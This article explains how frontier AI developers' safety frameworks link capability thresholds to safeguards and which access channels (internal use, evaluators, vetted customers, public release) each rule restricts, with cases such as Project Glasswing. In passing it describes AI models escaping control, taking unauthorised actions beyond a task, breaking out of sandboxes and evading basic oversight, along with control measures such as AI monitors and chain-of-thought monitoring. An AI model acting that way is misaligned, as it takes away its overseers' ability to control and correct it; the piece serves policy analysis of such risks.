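# Who can use an AI model before or without its public release: access channels and release thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

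## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the ways a model can be used

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is roughly as capable as any in existence at the time. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini are examples. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, similarly defines frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. Models leave the class as more capable ones appear, so a frontier model from 2023 is no longer one.

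The core of a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else depends on a service operated by someone who has the weights, usually a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

Developers can use a model internally, give it to testers, or supply it to selected companies and government bodies without releasing it to the public. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. The rules for such cases come largely from policies that developers write for themselves.

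### Safety frameworks and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents deal with severe harm and leave most everyday problems, such as biased or false answers, to other policies. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) described severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares twelve frameworks. The three dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research.

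A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller models that scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse) and monitor accounts. They can also vet users before granting access and protect the weights against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lists "restricting deployment to trusted users" as a possible mitigation, alongside refusals and the removal of material from training data. Limiting who may use a model can therefore be one of the safeguards a framework requires, and a developer may cite that limit to justify deploying a model that it would not give to everyone.

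### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in a safety framework, at which the framework requires more safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and the more severe Critical. Under the 2025 wording, which METR reproduces, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

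Developers need these thresholds because they cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Anthropic once compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. Manufacturers would then have to test every car for powers that nobody had designed into it.

The process starts with evaluation. A test can easily understate what a model can do, because the model may refuse the question or need better tools or prompts, so developers try to correct for this. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question, without safeguards, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy treated a dangerous ability as present if extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training would bring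 it out.

Next, someone must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a survey of practices for frontier companies, recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too immature to provide such tests for every risk, and it suggested buffers, which are lower thresholds that trigger action before the model reaches the main one. Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words. METR observed that xAI and the coding company Magic relied much more on benchmark scores.

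If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards required at that threshold and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the leadership, which decides. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the board could reverse a decision, and the leadership could decide without the advisory group. The company that wants to use or sell the model therefore also judges its risk, and METR noted in an earlier edition of its comparison that nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable.

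Thresholds differ in which steps require safeguards. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the safeguards for High must be in place before OpenAI deploys the model, while those for Critical also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A release threshold is one whose safeguards must be in place before a stated group gets the model. The framework's choice of group affects who can use the model before those safeguards are in place.

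The developer usually reports the outcome in a system card, a document published at launch that covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. Anthropic promised in 2023 that its cards would cover capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. A developer can publish a card without releasing the model to the public. Anthropic issued the card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Most outsiders could not try the model at that time.

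### How the frameworks began

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, basing its structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. AI Safety Level 1 covered models that posed no risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at Level 2. It put off defining Level 4 and above, arguing that nobody could yet specify safeguards for systems that did not exist. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

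The following month, the British government, which was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, encouraged other frontier companies to publish their policies. OpenAI published its beta framework on 18 December. Under this framework, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, including those from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety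 Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published one by then. METR found capability thresholds, the central part of a framework, in only nine of the twelve.

Companies have since rewritten these early texts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest being version 3.3, from May 2026, and its successor, version 3.4. The later versions are longer and more detailed, though not obviously stricter. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, credited five large developers with fuller frameworks but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

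### Access channels

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that both the frameworks and the laws that regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them set out what developers should do as capability rises, but include very little about who may obtain that capability. Deciding who may obtain it requires a way to describe who has access.

An access channel is a way for a definable group to use a model. Channels differ in who can use the model, which safeguards apply to that use, and who can see what users do. The last difference is easy to overlook, but it matters because a developer cannot stop misuse that it has no way to see.

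Earlier work sorted releases by how much access they gave outsiders. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) used this gradient to argue that "open or closed" is a false choice. The gradient is less useful at the closed end, where thousands of the developer's employees may use a model that has no outside users. Dividing that end more finely gives seven access channels.

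| Channel | Who gets in | Which safeguards usually apply | Who can see the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The developer's research and safety staff | Security around the weights; refusals often absent during tests | The developer |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, for practical work | Whatever internal controls the developer has set up | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testers and government institutes | Contracts and secure access; often fewer refusals | The evaluator and, depending on the set-up, the developer |
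| Vetted customers | Organisations or people whom the developer selects or approves | Vetting, monitoring, and the public's refusals or fewer | The developer, if it keeps records |
| Governments as users | Public bodies, for their own work | The terms of each agreement | Depends on whose computers run the model |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms and pays | Refusals, misuse classifiers, monitoring | The developer, if it keeps records |
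| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Trained refusals, which users can remove | Only the user, or whoever hosts the model |

The top two rows differ in purpose. An engineer is testing the model when she gives it old programming problems to measure its score, and deploying it internally when she asks it to repair code the company relies on, even if the model and the building are the same. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that internal deployment should have its own rules because the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Some frameworks count internal use as "deployment", while others are less clear.

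Outside evaluators may need a version of a model without its refusals to find out what it could do if misused. The British government's survey recommended giving them one, along with enough time and a secure way to fine-tune it. This small group may therefore temporarily have access to a more dangerous model than any paying customer will get. The survey also warned against letting evaluators download the weights unless their security was good enough, and mentioned identity checks and watermarked copies as precautions.

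Developers often call the vetted-customer channel "preview" or "early access". "Restricted release" is more exact, and the term is "trusted access" when approved users meet fewer refusals than the public does. A government can appear in the table twice, since one agency may test a model for dangers while another uses it to write reports or plan operations, and the conditions may differ. Published weights differ from every channel above them in the table because the developer can close an account but cannot delete copies of the weights from other people's computers.

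### Three kinds of risk

Anthropic's first policy separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one. The first group covered misuse by customers, malicious employees, or attackers who had taken over an employee's account. The second covered theft of the weights and the model escaping on its own while the developer is using it. Theft and escape call for different defences, so it makes sense to work with three risks: misuse by a user, theft of the weights, and unauthorised action by the model itself.

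The risk of misuse depends on who the users are and what the model will do for them. General availability gives access to the most unknown users, so developers apply their strictest refusals and monitoring there. Vetted customers are fewer and their identities are known, but if the model refuses them less often, their accounts are more useful for an attacker to steal. Employees are an even smaller group and may face the lightest controls.

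A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, even before any release. The risk grows with the number of places that hold a copy, so it is higher when an evaluator or government agency runs the model on its own machines than when it sends requests to the developer's. A customer who uses an API never holds the weights. Refusals and classifiers do little to prevent misuse of stolen weights, because a thief can train the refusals away and run the model without the classifiers. According to evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had done less to keep their earlier voluntary promises on weight security than those in any other area.

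The risk of unauthorised action depends on what the model can reach and how long it works without a person checking. Vetting users does not remove this risk, because a model given a harmless task by an honest user may still break into a system that the task did not require. OpenAI recognised this in 2023 when it asked for dependable evidence that any model at the Critical level would not begin tasks of that severity without explicit instructions. Internal deployment is a particular worry because of its privileged access and high-stakes applications, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists among the features that distinguish it from outside use.

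A developer that withholds a model from the public closes two of the seven channels, general availability and published weights. This helps considerably against misuse because it keeps out strangers, and it follows the British government's advice to start with small or reversible deployments so that problems are found while they are still small. It helps much less against theft, because the weights sit on the same servers as before. It may not reduce unauthorised action at all if the developer's staff keep using the model with broad permissions. Withholding the model also removes one source of correction. Users of a public model notice when it misbehaves and complain, and companies often respond, but a fault in a model that only employees use can stay unknown outside the company.

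## What counts as deployment, and which uses each threshold restricts

When a framework requires safeguards before deployment, its effect depends on what the developer counts as deployment. If only releases to outsiders count, staff can use a dangerous model before those safeguards exist. OpenAI uses "deployment" throughout version 2 of its Preparedness Framework without defining it. Google defines the term and distinguishes several kinds of release.

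Both companies keep revising their frameworks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the risk categories and the High and Critical thresholds from version 2 of the framework. Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

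### How the two companies define deployment

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides releases by who receives the model. External deployment is release to anyone outside Google, and internal deployment is release to Google employees only. A low-risk external deployment is a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. A high-risk internal deployment gives employees the model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building Google's internal security systems or automating machine-learning research.

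Google judges an internal deployment by what employees do with the model, but it defines a low-risk external deployment only by its size and privacy. If Google gave twenty vetted security firms a model that rarely refused to write attack code, that release would fit the definition as well as a heavily guarded preview for twenty publishers. Google's reviewers could still treat the security firms' version more strictly, because they also consider how well the safeguards work and how much harm misuse could do.

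OpenAI's framework refers to external deployment, internal deployment and "large-scale" internal deployment without explaining them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) comes closest to defining them, by dividing a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations "more broadly". A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

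These descriptions leave it unclear whether some uses count as deployment. The research stage includes some use of models, so a team whose model ran experiments in a sandbox for a month might not have deployed it, even if the results were very useful to the company. It is also unclear whether a preview for ten companies makes a model available "more broadly", although most people would call that an external deployment. The post has less standing than the framework, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must review any change to the framework.

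OpenAI wrote a third text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. It covers models that the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. When OpenAI (2026) announced this framework in May, the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Which models the developer must assess

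A threshold restricts nothing until somebody checks whether a model has reached it. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks it has not already dealt with in a report on safeguards. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, "including significant agents deployed only internally"
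- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
- a minor update, or a smaller model derived from a larger one, that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

An agentic system, or agent, is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or browsing the web. The clause on internal agents extends the framework to some models that no customer will ever use. But it covers only agents that are "significant" and represent a "substantial" advance, and OpenAI defines neither adjective. A model that only answered scientists' questions about viruses, and that only employees could use, would not match any of the four examples. The examples are not exhaustive, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI could still choose to assess such a model. OpenAI can also assess a version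 from the middle of training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

Google carries out its full assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. Between full assessments, Google runs lighter checks on new versions and sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

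A model that Google never released would therefore have no fixed date for a full assessment. Google commits to managing risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own research. So its staff could discover that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, but Google would decide when to assess it.

A footnote in Google's text also lets the company skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. Its reviewers must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is reasonable for a small preview, because the decision doesn't depend on the model being below the threshold. But the reviewers must decide before anyone has fully measured the model's abilities, which could be well past the threshold.

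### Safeguards for use by outsiders

OpenAI's table of requirements covers three categories of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where a model reaches High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating either entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

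In the third category, AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls for a model at High, even if it sells the model. These controls protect the model and its weights from theft and tampering. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model OpenAI deployed externally at this threshold. The lighter rule made little difference for Astra, because the model had also reached High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity.

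The requirements for outside use apply to a preview for vetted companies as well as to a public launch, since OpenAI makes no exception for small releases. However, the choice of users can help to satisfy them. OpenAI must show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm, using at least one of three arguments:

- users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it
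- monitoring will stop misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable
- the people who have access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

OpenAI calls the last argument "trust-based access". It could support this argument with identity checks, an established relationship with the customer, measures that stop banned users from returning, or a gradual expansion to larger groups. It could also vary the conditions by user, such as request limits or permission to fine-tune. Since one argument is enough for each route to harm, the text would allow OpenAI to rely on vetting alone.

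How much this restricts OpenAI depends on the standard of proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI promises to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and set a level for it to meet, but it makes those choices for each deployment and describes its published examples as illustrations. Outside readers therefore cannot tell how often a safeguard may fail before OpenAI must withhold the model. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or different deployment conditions, which could include a smaller group of users.

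Similarly, once a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company must develop safeguards, which may include user verification, test them, and have its reviewers accept the remaining risk before any external deployment. At a critical capability level, Google must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also treats the size of a release as evidence about its risk, reasoning that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones.

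The companies restrict external release for somewhat different dangers. Google has a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in version 2 and handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Google has also added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model can therefore need a review before release at Google even if OpenAI's framework would require no safeguards for a similar one.

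### Safeguards for use by staff

Only one entry at High in OpenAI's table specifically restricts use by the company's own employees. A model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills that could also work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control every other risk.

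OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing that the model cannot carry out such tasks alone, or that it reliably follows human values or its instructions. It could also rely on oversight that catches harmful actions, or on a system that denies the model the means to take them. Practical measures include a second AI that monitors the first, human approval for certain actions, limits on the model's passwords and permissions, and logs that the model cannot edit.

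The rule does not define "large-scale". A thousand employees might each ask the model a few questions a day, or one engineer might run a thousand copies of it overnight. The second seems more dangerous if the worry is unauthorised action, but a rule based on the number of employees would not cover it.

The absence of a similar rule for self-improvement is harder to explain, because the definition of High in that category describes use by staff. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Yet the table requires only security controls. These limit employees' access according to their jobs and require the company to log it, but they do little to restrict what an authorised researcher lets the model do.

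The critique of version 2 also pointed out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. There is a partial exception in OpenAI's list of dangers it is still studying, which includes the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. To address this ability, OpenAI plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model at High or Critical in any category. It deferred deciding how the ability should affect internal and external deployment.

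OpenAI has gone further in practice. Before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In its November post, OpenAI added that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The entry for High self-improvement requires none of these measures, so OpenAI could drop them for a future model at that threshold without breaking the rule.

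The safeguards that Google's misuse thresholds require do not apply to internal deployment. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, put malicious employees and malicious customers in the same risk category. Google may be right that its staff pose little danger compared with the public, but that conclusion depends on its current assessment, for which the framework gives no figures.

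Google's requirements for staff use come instead from its thresholds for AI research and misalignment. A model reaches the lower research threshold when Google has used it to make AI progress much faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. At either threshold, Google must have safeguards in place and judge the remaining risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment.

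A less demanding threshold concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, taking high-risk internal deployments into account. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before answering or acting.

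OpenAI's and Google's frameworks would treat the same model differently. If a model were excellent at hacking but had reached none of Google's research or stealth thresholds, OpenAI would need misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, while Google would need only to secure the weights and apply its normal staff controls. If a model greatly sped up AI research but was poor at hacking, Google would need safeguards before letting it automate research, while OpenAI's table would require only security controls unless the model reached the Critical threshold.

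### Requirements during training and testing

OpenAI's Critical threshold applies earliest in a model's development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In biology and chemistry, a Critical model might help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to laboratory equipment. In self-improvement, one way a model can reach Critical is by producing a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that rate for several months.

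For all three categories, the table requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another clause also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. Version 2 contains no Critical standard. OpenAI had no model at that level in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. But when OpenAI designated its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it linked to the April 2025 framework.

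A developer can also withdraw its own rule to halt development. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause.

Google requires no deployment safeguards for further development at any threshold, but it does require security, which it rates on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. For its misuse thresholds, it recommends level "2+", which should protect against insiders and against well-resourced groups without state support. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that can automate a research team. Google can accept a lower level if it judges its existing protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better.

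OpenAI may eventually extend its requirements to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. That would require a safety argument before anybody used the model for practical work, even if the model had reached no threshold. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalise the practice.

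### How a rival's model can change the requirements

Both companies may relax their requirements in response to other developers. OpenAI's marginal risk clause lets it adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and must announce it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

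Google considers rivals' models as one factor in its ordinary review. If a similarly capable model is already public with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk of misuse. The framework does not require Google to announce that it reached its decision this way. For its AI research thresholds, Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards, although it may consider them when setting security.

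The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The risk is that each developer uses another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but does not prevent it, since a company can lower its standard a long way and still be slightly more protective.

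Google's clause on deployment refers to publicly available models, whereas OpenAI's also covers a model that a rival has developed but not released. In principle, OpenAI could therefore weaken its safeguards because of a model that only another company's staff can use. It would probably struggle to confirm how well that company protects the model.

### The requirements by access channel

The table below applies OpenAI's and Google's frameworks to the seven access channels and shows what each framework requires beyond the security controls that apply to every channel. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards for every channel, because the requirement starts during development.

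| Access channel | OpenAI, at High | Google, at a critical capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Internal deployment | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use, in cybersecurity only | Safeguards and a safety case for high-risk use, at the AI research thresholds only |
| Outside evaluators | Not stated | Acceptance of the remaining risk; Google may skip the capability assessment for a small, private release |
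| Vetted customers | Misuse safeguards in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; vetting can count towards them | Safeguards and a safety case; Google may skip the capability assessment for a small, private release |
| Governments as users | Not stated | Not stated |
| General availability | Misuse safeguards in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Capability assessment, safeguards and a safety case |
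| Published weights | As for general availability, with tests that allow for fine-tuning by users | As for general availability; Google may waive the security level if the benefits of release outweigh the risks |

Neither company has a separate rule for governments as users. A government agency is outside the company, so the rules for external deployment presumably apply, but neither text specifies whether an agency may have a version of the model with fewer refusals or who would monitor how the agency uses it.

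### Six test cases

The first case is a model with a guarded public version and a less guarded one for vetted users. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles this. OpenAI gave its public version stricter limits and requires separate vetting for access to its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The frameworks handle this case fairly well. OpenAI tests for thresholds with a version that almost never refuses, so the result applies to both groups of users. It must then judge whether the safeguards are sufficient for each deployment, and the vetted version needs stronger vetting or monitoring to compensate for its weaker refusals. Google would treat the two versions as one model if they came from the same original training. Removing refusals adds no capability, so it might not trigger another capability assessment, but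 Google would still have to review the risk of the less guarded release.

A model that thousands of employees use but no customer ever buys is harder to classify. If it is an agent and a substantial advance, OpenAI's framework covers it. If it reached High in cybersecurity, thousands of users would surely count as large-scale, and OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment. If it reached High in biology, the same employees could use it with no safeguards against misuse beyond the security controls. At Google, the requirements would depend on what staff used the model for. Using it to automate AI research would count as a high-risk internal deployment, but Google would have to add safeguards only if it had found that the model had reached a research or stealth threshold. Google would normally establish this in the full assessment it does before external deployment, but this model is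 never deployed externally.

OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing, but its definitions also leave unclear whether giving a tester access to a model is itself a deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, received GPT-6.2 Astra with its protections against cyberattacks switched off. UNIAN reported that this version completed a simulated attack on a company's network in all twelve attempts. If giving the institute access were an ordinary external deployment, OpenAI would have to justify the missing protections, perhaps by arguing that it could trust the institute. Google's glossary is clearer, because it classes any release to an outside body as external and a small, private one as low-risk.

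Access for outside evaluators who work inside the company is even harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal resources, including unfinished versions of models and source code, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo planned to send six people for four months. The evaluators are not employees using a model for practical work, and their access does not make it available more broadly. OpenAI might count this access as part of its research stage. Google defines internal deployment as being for Google employees only, so similar access there would be external even if the evaluators worked on site.

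If a government runs a model on a classified network that the developer cannot monitor, this is an external deployment under both frameworks, by the ordinary meaning of the words. OpenAI could not rely on its own monitoring to catch misuse, so it would have to show that the model refuses dangerous requests or that the agency is trustworthy. If the agency held the weights, its staff might be able to remove the refusals, which would leave trust as the main argument. Google could classify the arrangement as low-risk because it is small and private, even if the agency used the model for military operations. Google also revises its risk assessments using what it learns after release, but it would learn very little from a network it could not monitor.

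The last case is a model inside another company's product. The partner may be a single vetted organisation with millions of customers. Both frameworks treat supplying the model to the partner as external deployment, but neither explains how to classify the people who use it through the partner's product. This matters most for trust-based access. OpenAI must be able to trust "the actors who gain access to the model", which could mean the partner, which OpenAI has checked, or the partner's customers, whom OpenAI has never identified. Google's definition of a low-risk release is similarly ambiguous, because a contract with one company is private, but the release is not small if that company then offers the model's abilities to anyone who pays.

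## Restricted release to vetted organisations

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran large restricted releases in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity. The same skills help defenders find and fix flaws and attackers find and exploit them, so refusals strict enough to stop attackers also obstruct defenders. Both companies responded by checking who the user is. Anthropic began with partners it picked itself, and by autumn both companies were taking applications.

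### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected partners access to the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the partners maintained important software infrastructure, and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that wide access could speed up attacks as well as repairs.

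Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted the launch terms. Anthropic expected partners to search their own systems for flaws, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests (simulated attacks that reveal a system's weaknesses). It offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and Google, which develops competing models.

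Anthropic had already used the model on open-source software and reported a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a server running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found a matching fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. In another test, Anthropic asked two models to write programs that exploit known Firefox flaws. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Willison thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of Linux and other projects were independently reporting a surge of good AI-written bug reports, though he also remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity.

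By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count doesn't show how many were repaired, and the company acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over fifteen countries, without naming them in the announcement. Many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

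This standard favoured companies whose software many others depend on, and few hospitals or local water companies could meet it on their own. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, which was too many for it to select by hand.

### Why Anthropic restricted access

No capability threshold required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had assessed four risks (known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research) and judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. The four did not include cyberattacks, which were the main reason for the restriction.

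Anthropic therefore restricted the model at its own discretion and could have released it to everyone without breaking its framework. It could also widen access later without showing that it met any published standard. OpenAI formally has less freedom, because its framework does set thresholds for cybersecurity.

The position on biology is less clear. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a successor from September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It kept the previous model's biology safeguards on the public version, and these are at least connected to an assessment under the framework.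 For cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote that it had "opted for a wider safety margin" while it improved its classifiers, which again describes a choice.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released each new model of this class in two versions. Claude Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in those fields, for users Anthropic has vetted. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported that Glasswing partners could switch from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 on the day it launched. A US export-control order interrupted access to both versions later that month.

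The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from 9 November. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An older model responds to blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust. Since version 5.1, the classifiers have allowed anyone to use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

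The public can buy most of the model's capabilities as Fable, so approved users gain very little from Mythos outside the two restricted fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same starting prices for both versions, $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. On a test of scientific computing tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards.

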